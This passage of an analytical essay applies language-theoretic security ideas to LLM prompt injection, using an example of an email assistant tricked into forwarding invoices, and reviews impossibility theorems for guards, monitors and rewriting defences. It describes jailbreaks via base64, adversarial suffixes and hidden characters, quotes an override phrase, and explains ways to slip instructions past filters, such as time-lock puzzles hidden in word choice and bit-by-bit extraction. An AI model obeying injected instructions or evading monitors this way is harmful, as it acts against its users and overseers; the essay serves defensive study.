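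The imitation takes extra messages because the server always fills the first empty slot. To alter a pair in a particular slot, the imitator must fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and then empty them. That takes at most 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker who flips a bit and sends *n* messages therefore succeeds no more often than one who sends *n* + 10,000 messages without flipping a bit, so the probability of success is at most (*n* + 10,000)/2³².

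Dullien concludes that the flip gives an attacker no advantage of "even a single bit", which here means it can't double the odds of success. His bound supports this only for attackers who send at least 10,000 messages. For an attacker who sends ten messages, the bound allows the odds to grow about a thousandfold, though only to about one in 430,000. The proof also assumes that the server is secure when its memory is intact, and Dullien leaves readers to verify the list of possible flips from the program's code. An attacker who could flip two bits or corrupt the registers would need a separate analysis.

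### Computing power is the wrong test

Dullien judges an attack technique by whether it lets the attacker violate a security property. Security researchers often demonstrate a technique's strength by showing that it is Turing-complete, which Dullien calls a misuse of the term. A developer could deliberately build a machine with two counters that users can raise, lower and compare with zero. If the counters have no upper limit, the machine can compute anything, yet its users violate no security property by programming it. The attack on the linked list does violate one, but it takes only two messages after the flip and needs no general computation. Turing-completeness does matter if the attacker can run arbitrary computations on arbitrary memory, because the attacker can then put the program into any state.

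Researchers still use the older test. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary features of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, combine into a Turing-complete system. The paper's conditions are storage, arithmetic, conditional branches and loops. Nearly every useful program has these, so meeting the conditions is weak evidence of a security flaw. The paper's stronger evidence is a working attack that uses OpenSSL's code to renegotiate a connection partway through and bypass a check on encryption strength. The attack violates a specific security rule, and it would matter just as much if TLS were not Turing-complete.

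The password server also qualifies LangSec's emphasis on the power of input languages. Both versions accept the same inputs and emulate the same intended machine. A recognizer for pairs of 32-bit numbers is trivial to write, and it would accept every message in the attack. The versions differ in their data structures. In the linked list, the number in one cell determines which other cells the server reads and overwrites, so one wrong address gives ordinary inputs new effects. Dullien suspects that this kind of indirection makes unexploitable programs hard to write, but he presents this as a question for further research.

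Dullien's example does not refute LangSec, because a recognizer is meant to stop inputs from putting a program into a weird state, and Dullien's attacker bypasses the input checks. It does show that a simple input language is not enough to make a program robust once something else has gone wrong. In their 2017 slides, *Overlooked Foundations*, Bratus and Shubina hypothesize that vulnerabilities will be dense wherever checking inputs for a security property is undecidable. The linked-list server is a finite machine, so every such question about it is decidable in principle, but an attacker can still defeat it by flipping one bit.

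Dullien treats "provably correct" and "unexploitable" as separate properties. A program is provably correct if no input can lead it into a weird state through its own code. It is unexploitable by a given attacker if every weird state that attacker can reach resolves harmlessly. A correct program can therefore still be exploitable by someone who can corrupt its memory. A faultless linked-list server, for example, would be.

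Dullien nevertheless expects unexploitable programs to be the exception. A proof that an attack is impossible must cover every reachable weird state, and he cites bugs, including some in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, that many experts wrongly dismissed as unexploitable. He recommends defences that detect weird states and stop the program. If a defence blocks only one known technique, an attacker may need to find a workaround just once, because it can be reused in later attacks on the same target.

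### Weird machines as insecure compilation

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, object that programmers rarely think of their programs as state machines. They start instead with a program in a high-level source language and its compiled version in a lower-level target language. An attack on the compiled version is an exploit if it produces behaviour that no code written in the source language could produce by interacting with the original program. The weird machine is the set of all such behaviours.

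In the paper's SQL example, the source program takes a user's number and returns that user's record. The source language guarantees that the input is an integer. The compiled version accepts a string and pastes it into a query, so an attacker who enters `0 OR true` gets the entire table. No integer could make the source program return the entire table, so the attack is an exploit.

The definition can also be used to show that a repair is complete. Suppose a source program, written in a language with no negative numbers, prints whatever number it receives, but its compiled version also accepts negative numbers. Adding a check that prints nothing for a negative input doesn't fully eliminate the weird machine, because the source program always prints something. Printing zero instead eliminates it, because the source program could also have printed zero.

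Paykin and colleagues judge an attack by its result rather than by the states it passes through, so they sometimes disagree with Dullien. If a C program relies on undefined behaviour (operations to which the language standard gives no meaning), they do not count it as an attack if a legitimate program could have produced the same result. They do count an unintended move between two sane states, such as a server going from "logged out" to "logged in" without a password. Dullien's definition of exploitation excludes this case because the server never enters a weird state, although his proof about the flat array does deal with flips from one sane state to another.

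Their definition also has odd results. If the source language assumes unlimited memory, an attack that makes the compiled program run out of memory and report an error counts as an exploit. An attack that extracts a password written into the source code does not, because another source program could have printed the same password. Under this definition, a program designed to store its users' passwords unencrypted has no flaw either, since the compiled version does just what the source program does. Under Dullien's approach, that design is flawed if the specification includes a security property that forbids it. Both approaches require someone to state precisely what the program should do, which is easy for a password server and much harder for a language model.

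## Does the argument carry over to language models?

LangSec researchers usually worry that programmers can't reliably tell valid inputs from invalid ones. An LLM has no invalid inputs, because any sequence of tokens produces a prediction of the next token. Some LangSec concepts still apply to an LLM, but others apply only to the software around it. The table compares these concepts with Alice's email assistant.

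| LangSec concept | Counterpart in the assistant | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Input language | Every sequence of tokens short enough for the model to read | Fits, but includes everything |
| Recognizer | A check that always answers yes | Has nothing to do |
| Permitted effect | An action that Alice or the developer authorized | Fits, but depends on more than the email |
| Parser equivalence | A filter that reads each email as the model does | Fits well |
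| Minimal computational power | A model that can do only the task at hand | Fits, but removes the generality people want |
| Intended machine | What the developer and Alice want, mostly unwritten | Fits the application better than the model |
| Weird state | The model's state after a meaningless string that defeats its training | Loose resemblance |

### An input language with nothing outside it

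The set of all strings over an alphabet is a regular language, which a single-state automaton can recognize by accepting everything. Because a language model accepts any string of tokens, its input language is at least as easy to check as a date format, as measured by the Chomsky hierarchy. The context window, which limits how many tokens the model can read at once, adds only a length check.

LangSec requires a recognizer to finish checking the input before any other code acts on it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may resemble a recognizer, but it doesn't meet this requirement, because it produces a refusal by processing the request with the same network it would otherwise use to comply.

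Validity therefore depends on the other half of LangSec's definition, whether the input causes a permitted change. For the assistant, that means an action that Alice or the developer authorized. Bob's email and the supplier's can be identical, so a more powerful test of the email wouldn't help. This is a different obstacle from undecidability. A bank faces a mild version of it. A withdrawal request is valid only if the account is open, but the bank's software can look that up in a database. Alice's wishes, by contrast, are in an English sentence that something has to interpret.

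The chat template is the only part of the prompt with a real grammar, and LangSec's advice works well there. Programmers can fix the flaw that lets attackers forge role markers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, calls it equivalent to SQL injection.

Parser equivalence also carries over. A filter that screens Alice's mail is a second parser, and it has to read each message as the model will. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks that put a forbidden request into another language or into base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that can't decode base64 treats the request as a harmless block of characters, but the model can still read it. *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* (Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues) reports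 that defences designed for natural-language attacks fail against other kinds of text.

A parser mismatch can also occur between a human reviewer and a model. Von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), cite an attack that puts invisible characters in the configuration files of coding assistants. The reviewer sees nothing unusual in the file, but the model reads instructions to write malicious code.

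### A machine that nobody specified

Dullien defined weird states relative to an intended machine, and nobody has specified such a machine for an LLM. Developers describe the behaviour they want in prose, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec*, and then train the model on examples. The network isn't a translation of that prose, so no engineer can go through its internal states and mark the intended ones.

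The application is easier to specify than the model, and Willison stressed in 2023 that it is the application that prompt injection attacks. Alice's firm could require that Alice approve the recipient before any mail leaves the firm. That is a security property in Dullien's sense, and an injected email that gets the invoices forwarded to a recipient she hasn't approved violates it, regardless of what happened inside the model.

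But the model need not enter a weird state. When the supplier asks for invoices, the assistant finds and forwards them just as it does for Bob. Dullien's attacker, by contrast, had to corrupt a bit before the password server's ordinary instructions did anything unintended. According to *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the supplier's request works because developers train models to follow instructions anywhere in their input.

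The same paper offers some evidence for that explanation. It tests models made with JATMO, a method that takes a model with no instruction training and trains it on a single task. An automated tool that repeatedly mutates its attack prompts sometimes succeeded against these models, but much less often than against instruction-trained ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training, because single-task models also differ from general ones in other ways.

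Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to change values in a program's memory. They argue that in both cases code and data have no clear boundary and attackers can build inputs of any complexity, so defenders who patch one attack at a time will lose. They say the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

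Prompt injection and memory corruption have led to similar arms races between attackers and defenders, but their causes differ. Memory corruption begins with a bug, and programmers can avoid nearly all such bugs by using a language like Rust, which rules out the unsafe operations. Prompt injection needs no bug, and a defense that blocked all instructions in English would also block the user's.

Meaningless suffixes are closer to weird states. *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack by Zou and colleagues that generates strings to add to a forbidden question, such as how to make a bomb. With the right string added, models such as ChatGPT answer the question. The string can look like gibberish, and nobody trained the model to treat it as permission. This resembles the password server reading a secret as a password, because in both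 cases ordinary operations act on a situation no designer considered.

The resemblance is loose, however, because designers never considered most of the inputs a model can receive, including harmless ones. Williams-King and colleagues point out that a model can act on far more inputs than safety training can cover. If every unconsidered state counted as weird, nearly all of a model's states would be weird, and the term would no longer distinguish attacks from harmless inputs.

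### The confused deputy

The older idea of a confused deputy describes the supplier's email better. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from the late 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

1. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. They could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there.
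3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory.
4. A customer entered the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. Limiting the compiler to the customer's own directory wouldn't work, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking every file in the compiler's directory wouldn't work either, because some users may have legitimate access to files there. Blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the list of blocked files whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

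Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and "no way to keep them apart". Alice's assistant is in a similar position because it acts on a stranger's words with Alice's authority over her mailbox. Simple checks fail for similar reasons. A ban on outside addresses would block Bob's accountant, and no list of suspicious phrases is complete. The danger also arose at a similar point, when the assistant gained the forwarding tool. An assistant that could only summarize mail could not have sent out the invoices.

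Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Customers would pass the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler. The compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics.

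This works because different parts of the compiler's code write the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer can specify which authority each part uses. A model has no such parts and generates each tool call from the whole sequence of tokens. Nothing reliably records whether Alice's words or the supplier's led to a given call. The supplier also has more influence than Hardy's customer, who chose only the file, because the supplier chooses the action as well.

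David C makes this distinction when he calls LLMs inherently confusable. He says developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with an LLM. He endorses a simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text keeps only the privileges that person has. The assistant would then have no power over Alice's mailbox while reading the supplier's email. It would also have none while reading Bob's email, unless Alice could restore some for that one task.

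### What it means that a prompt can compute anything

LangSec's strongest warnings concern Turing-complete inputs, and researchers have shown that prompts can be Turing-complete under certain conditions. The conditions matter because, as Schuurmans (2023) explains in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, a model on its own is only a finite automaton if it reads a limited number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens allow 10 to the power of 500,000 different full windows, but that number is still finite, while a Turing machine has unlimited memory.

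Schuurmans therefore connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. Simple pattern-matching code fetched each prompt from the memory and stored the results there. With a suitable set of prompts, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. The universal machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, dispensed with the external memory and the code that managed it. Their model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, works through a string of symbols in repeated steps:

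1. The model receives a fixed list of 2,027 rules, followed by two neighbouring symbols from the string.
2. It outputs the one or two symbols that the matching rule specifies.
3. The output goes on the end of the string, and the window moves along by one symbol.

The string serves as the memory. It can grow only because 16 of the 2,027 rules output two symbols, and without those rules the system would be no more powerful than a linear-bounded automaton. The researchers checked every rule and found the model applied each correctly. The model can therefore simulate the same universal machine on any input, if it always picks the most likely token and something outside its context window stores a string of unlimited length.

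In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about prompting. They construct a single Transformer (the kind of network behind most LLMs) that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The prompt is a program with a few kinds of instruction: move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. The network writes down each step and reconstructs the contents of the tapes from that record. It needs these written steps because a Transformer that has to answer immediately can't even compute parity, which is whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s.

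The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited room for written steps, and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens. Qiu and colleagues show that limited precision is enough, provided it grows with the logarithm of the input's length plus the running time. A million-step computation needs roughly twice as many digits as a thousand-step one. The guarantee therefore no longer holds on hardware with a fixed number of digits once the input or computation is long enough. The researchers designed the network by hand, and its prompts use 23 special tokens instead of English, so the theorem doesn't show that any trained model can do the same.

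None of this shows that LLMs are insecure. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that, with the same way of generating text, even a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine. Such a model predicts each symbol from the three before it, so it is little more than a lookup table. They also conjecture that almost any randomly initialized language model is universal before training. If they are right, universality is common even among models that can't follow English instructions, malicious or otherwise.

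The supplier's attack doesn't need universality either, since it takes one polite request and a few tool calls. Conversely, a browser runs JavaScript, a Turing-complete language, from every site its user visits, and the risk depends on what that code can reach. CERT.at notes that attackers have often broken out of the restricted environment in which browsers run such code. But each time they crossed a boundary that the browser's developers had defined and could repair.

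Universality does limit what a defender can predict. For an idealized model with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every prompt whether the model will ever make a particular tool call. Software that checks each call when the model makes it doesn't need that prediction.

### Data and commands on one channel

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, compares LLMs to the American phone network of the 1960s. AT&T's switches took commands from tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. People made free calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the right tone, 2,600 hertz. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it couldn't stop this kind of trick until the 1980s, when a new system sent the commands over a separate channel.

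Schneier argues that nobody can currently separate an LLM's data from its commands in this way, because people want the data to affect what the model does. He calls this "a feature, not a bug", though he expects researchers to find a way to separate them someday. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) similarly argues that blurring code and data is central to what models can do, and that developers should rely on several layers of defence instead of trying to clean the input perfectly.

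This reasoning has a limited scope because users want untrusted text to affect some outputs and not others. A summary of the supplier's email has to depend on the email, but the decision to forward invoices doesn't. These two kinds of output become hard to separate only when Alice delegates, as when she tells the assistant to do what Bob asks.

Traditional computers don't separate code from data as strictly as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) says when it contrasts them with LLMs. CERT.at points out that ordinary memory holds patterns of bits without regard to how the processor will interpret them. Operating systems add the separation by marking some regions of memory as non-executable, and the processor enforces it. The nearest equivalent in a prompt is a role marker, but nothing enforces it.

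Schneier, Brodt and colleagues go further and claim that a planted instruction has the same authority as a system command. They overlook the training that teaches models to rank their sources. Like David C, they advise limiting the damage from injections that succeed, and this advice doesn't depend on their claim about authority.

David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Researchers try to detect such text, train models to give priority to real instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but he regards all of these defences as an overlay on how LLMs work. His argument is about current LLMs and does not prove that no model could ever enforce the distinction between instructions and data.

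He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equally complete fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies adding LLMs to most of their applications will repeat the pattern, with no equivalent of parameterized queries to stop the attacks.

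### Formal languages in outputs and tools

Von Hippel and Miyazono apply LangSec to model output. Developers often need a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON so that other software can use it, and tool calls need one too. At one company that hosts models, about 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls. These formats have grammars, so LangSec's methods apply to them directly.

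One of the two dangers Von Hippel and Miyazono see is in the parsers that read the model's output. Developers extend these parsers as customers ask for features, and usually run them alongside the main application without isolating them. An attacker who can influence the model might get it to produce output that triggers a bug in the parser. The weird machine would then be the familiar kind, in ordinary code, and the model would only deliver the input.

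The other danger is in the tools the model uses. In an example from von Hippel's slides, a user asks about a customer named "Bob" but adds a second database command to the name. The model copies both into its query, and the server returns the company's secret keys along with Bob's record. The small language that Hansen and Patterson devised for a login form would solve this problem. A parser that allows only a lookup by name would reject the query without anyone having to trust the model.

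The supplier's email is a harder case because the resulting tool call names a real tool, a real message and a properly formatted address, so it passes any check of its grammar. A policy can forbid all mail to outside addresses, but it can't be used to tell from the call alone whether Alice wanted these invoices sent to this address. Von Hippel and Miyazono's remedies, which include stricter type checks, formal proofs and sandboxes, all need someone to state formally what the system may do. Their claim that AI security is inherently a LangSec problem is therefore convincing for outputs that are malformed or always forbidden, but less convincing for actions that are permitted only in some situations.

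Hugo O'Connor's *CBCL* (2026) applies the same principle to the messages that AI agents send one another. It confines every message, including those that add new vocabulary, to a deterministic context-free language. Receiving software can then parse each message reliably, but an agent can still request the wrong invoices in a message that fits the grammar.

O'Connor presented this work at the 2026 LangSec workshop. The organizers also scheduled a panel on whether LangSec can help AI and what might connect AI with weird machines. The published programme lists the panel's questions but no answers. Other talks covered how AI can help LangSec, for example by writing the specifications needed to prove a program correct.

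### People accept open-ended language too

Companies safely employ receptionists, who can be told anything, so accepting any sentence doesn't by itself make a system impossible to secure. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan consider why people resist malicious instructions better than language models do. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker understands the demand but doesn't obey it.

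Schneier and Raghavan say people have three layers of defence: instincts about risk, a sense of whom to trust learned from repeated dealings, and procedures from their employers, including when to ask a manager. People also tend to stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. These defences can fail, as they did in the 1990s and 2000s when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. But the defences work often enough for restaurants to keep cash on the premises.

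This is a good objection to the last step of the LangSec argument. A system can be secure enough for its purpose even if one component accepts any input, as long as the procedures around that component limit the damage. The objection gives less reason to trust the model itself, because an attacker can rehearse in private against a copy of a model, and wording that works on one copy will often work on others. A con artist has to start again with each employee. Schneier and Raghavan also judge current LLMs to be far more gullible than people, which they attribute partly to training choices such as rewarding confident and agreeable answers.

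They are less sure how much better models could become. They call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but also write that nobody knows whether an LLM that receives trusted and untrusted text through one channel could be immune to it. Their reasons better support the second statement.

They suggest that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. A drive-through should choose speed and security, using a model trained only on food orders that refers everything else to a manager. Alice's assistant has to handle more than food orders, so to keep it secure she would have to give up some speed. If the assistant asked her before sending mail to any new address, Bob's accountant would wait a little longer for the March invoice, and the supplier would get nothing unless the email fooled Alice too.

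## What the impossibility theorems prove

Since 2023, researchers have published several mathematical proofs, each showing that a particular kind of defence for LLMs cannot be perfect. Some concern guards, which judge a text before anyone uses it, or monitors, which judge each action just before it happens and can stop it. Others concern software that rewrites prompts, or the model's own ability to identify the source of the text it processes. Each proof describes a simplified defence, so its relevance to Alice's assistant depends on how well the simplifications fit.

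### Perfect guards require decidable policies

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out exactly when a perfect guard exists. They use these definitions:

- A generator is a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and always produces an output. It is full if every finite string is a possible output.
- A policy is a set of forbidden strings.
- A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, and always stops with a verdict of "block" or "pass".
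- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound. The theorem is that an exact guard for a full generator exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide the policy, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to decide the policy. To find out whether a string is forbidden, a programmer runs the generator on every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it outputs the string, which eventually happens because the generator is full. The programmer then gives the guard that prompt and the string, and the guard's output shows whether the string is forbidden. An undecidable policy therefore can't have an exact guard.

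Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A sound guard therefore blocks infinitely many permitted strings. Using a more capable LLM as the guard doesn't change this, because an LLM is also a program.

What matters, then, is which policies are undecidable.

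| Forbidden outputs | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A finite-state automaton can find the phrases |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list exactly the true ones |
| Programs that would ever take a harmful action | No | Deciding this would solve the halting problem |
| Programs that would take a harmful action within a million steps | Yes | The guard can run the program for a million steps |
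| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader, with unlimited time and memory, to a harmful action | No | The message can tell the reader to carry out any program |

No guard can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is harmful. Given any program, a programmer can write a second one that simulates the first with no outside effects, then deletes the user's files if the first ever stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so a guard that always recognized harmful programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. As with SQL and PDF scripts, the difficulty is in determining a text's effects, not in parsing its syntax.

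Amer and colleagues warn against treating the last row of the table as a theorem about prompt injection. The obedient reader, unlike an assistant that sometimes obeys instructions in an email, carries out every encoded program without error or limit.

Fullness is also a strong assumption. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. Any finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists for every length limit, even if the policy is undecidable for strings in general. But there are far too many possible outputs to find that guard by listing them. Amer and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can produce the exact guard for every length limit. Their proof doesn't show that the guard for a particular product is impossible to build or would need a lot of computation.

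### Infinitely many errors, but no error rate

The theorem is about the number of strings, and Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum for a guard's average error. In typical use, each of a model's outputs has some probability, and however many outputs are possible, some finite set of them accounts for more than 99.9% of the total. A guard could pass the permitted members of that set and block every other string. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, although no general algorithm can construct it if the policy is undecidable.

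A guard with a low average error in typical use may still fail often when an attacker chooses the inputs. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that a given use is an attack, σ is the probability that an attack gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss when that happens. For example, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs at least $50,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. The bound also holds for decidable policies. The theorem doesn't provide values for α, σ or λ, so only measurements can show whether a guard is good enough.

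### Monitors can be exact where guards cannot

A similar theorem covers monitors. Here the policy is a set of forbidden action sequences, and once a sequence is forbidden, so is every continuation of it. An exact monitor exists if and only if that set is decidable.

This condition is often easy to meet. If the policy is a list of harmful actions, the monitor only has to compare each action with the list. No guard can always determine from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor can stop each deletion when the program attempts it. To do this, the monitor must be able to observe and block every action. It loses its advantage if the forbidden action is outputting text that violates an undecidable policy, because it then has to check the text just as a guard would.

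Alice's firm could therefore exactly enforce a ban on outside mail. A tool call alone doesn't show whether Alice wants the invoices sent. But if the monitor also records her clicks on an approval button, the firm can forbid any message without a matching click, and that policy is decidable. Amer and colleagues observe that whether a policy can be enforced exactly depends on how it is specified.

### Messages in code

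*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had applied the same body of theory to LLMs three years earlier. It used Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can censor descriptions of programs according to what the programs do. Amer and colleagues credit it with one direction of their guard theorem for policies of this kind.

Glukhov and colleagues recognized that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, so they proved a second result for outputs of limited length. This result assumes that if a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version its recipient can decode. For example, if instructions for a bomb are forbidden, so is a copy with every letter moved three places along the alphabet, provided the reader can move the letters back.

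If the model can apply any code a user describes, and the censor doesn't know which codes the user can undo, the censor has to forbid everything or nothing. For any forbidden text, some code turns it into a permitted sentence such as "The weather is lovely today". A user who knows that code could read the sentence as the forbidden text, so the censor must forbid the sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence.

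This is consistent with exact guards existing for bounded outputs, because Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, whereas here the policy depends on what the recipient knows.

The proof's weak point is that a user would already need a particular set of instructions to describe a code that turns them into a particular remark about the weather. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a code they could use without knowing the output in advance, such as encryption. Ordinary encrypted text looks like gibberish, which a guard could refuse, but it would then refuse some legitimate requests too.

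Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no secret code. In separate conversations, a user asks for a function that records keystrokes, a function that emails a file, and a message inviting someone to open an attachment. Each has honest uses, but together they can be used to steal passwords. A censor that checks each conversation separately can't detect the combination. Even a censor that permits only two outputs lets information through, because a user can have one stand for 0 and the other for 1 and extract a forbidden text bit by bit. This works only if the model follows the scheme faithfully and nothing blocks the user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat censorship as a security problem and use tools such as access controls, rather than rely on better classifiers.

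Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more broadly that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". For a large enough *n*, the statement is true of infinitely many harmful prompts, but no checker can verify it for any of them. If one could, a short program could search for the first prompt with a verified statement and output it, which would make the statement false.

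The unverifiable fact in Vassilev's proof is about how far the prompt can be compressed. A guard can block the prompt without determining this, for example by blocking every prompt, so the proof does not establish the broader claim.

### Filters too fast to find the attack

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under an assumption from cryptography, that even if an exact guard exists, it may be too slow to use.

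The main result assumes that a developer puts a filter in front of an LLM the developer doesn't trust. The filter's makers can test the LLM on prompts of their choice, but the filter can't inspect the LLM's internal workings and must run much faster than the LLM. The researchers consider a weaker filter realistic because one as powerful as the LLM would make the LLM redundant and would itself need checking. The result also assumes a source of innocent prompts varied enough to hide information in.

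For any such source, they prove, there are an LLM and an attacker that defeat every fast filter. The attacker's prompts make the LLM produce harmful output, and no filter much faster than the LLM can reliably distinguish them from innocent ones. The attack hides an instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve:

1. The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*.
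2. The puzzle is to square *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. The attacker, who knows *p* and *q*, can take a shortcut to the solution.
3. The attacker uses the solution as a key to encrypt the harmful instruction.
4. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt with a language model. Such a model normally uses random bits to choose among likely next words. The attacker replaces those bits with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, which also look random.
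5. The target LLM recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

For example, let *p* be 7 and *q* be 11, so that *n* is 77, and let *r* be 2 and *t* be 10. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. This is the same as raising 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With enormous primes and a billion squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. A filter without time to do them can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

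The unproven cryptographic assumption is that nobody can do the repeated squaring much faster without knowing the primes, even with many processors. A quantum computer able to factor *n* would break the puzzle. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles on a problem that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem can use these puzzles.

They also prove versions in which the LLM cooperates with the attacker. These rely on weaker assumptions and defeat slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time. If the LLM and the attacker share a secret key, the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hiding a single instruction requires no unproved assumption, because a random key as long as the message makes the encrypted message perfectly random. If the LLM has a public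 key that the attacker can use, the proof relies on public-key encryption.

The theorem also depends on the choice of LLM. Ball and colleagues prove that a vulnerable LLM exists by constructing one that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obeys the instructions they contain. They acknowledge that this is contrived, but note that attackers have later exploited flaws that once seemed contrived, as in the 2016 theft on Ethereum. Their warning makes sense for a company that runs a model from a supplier it distrusts. It is less relevant to Alice's assistant, since nobody has shown that ordinary models decode instructions hidden in the choice of adjectives in a stranger's email. If the attacker had to explain the decoding in the email, the filter could detect the explanation.

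Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful outputs can escape an output filter even if it runs for longer than the LLM. Their proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model. An output counts as harmful if it conceals a puzzle with a harmful solution, and the puzzle can be too hard for either the model or the filter to solve. This represents harm that appears only when someone acts on the output. Their informal example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. By contrast, a program can immediately check whether an email is going to an unapproved address.

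The paper concludes that developers can't align an intelligent model by leaving judgement to external filters. The theorems support this for fast filters on prompts and for harms that are extremely hard to compute. They don't rule out filters that can inspect the model or use as much computing time as it does, or monitors that enforce a simple rule about actions.

### Rewriting dangerous prompts

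Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a function that takes each prompt and passes either the same prompt or a new version to the model. Every prompt has a score for how harmful the model's response to it would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold and unsafe if its score is above it. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

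- It is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so that every prompt it passes on scores strictly below the threshold.

The theorem requires at least one safe prompt, at least one unsafe prompt, a connected space of prompts (roughly, one that is all in one piece), and a score that varies continuously.

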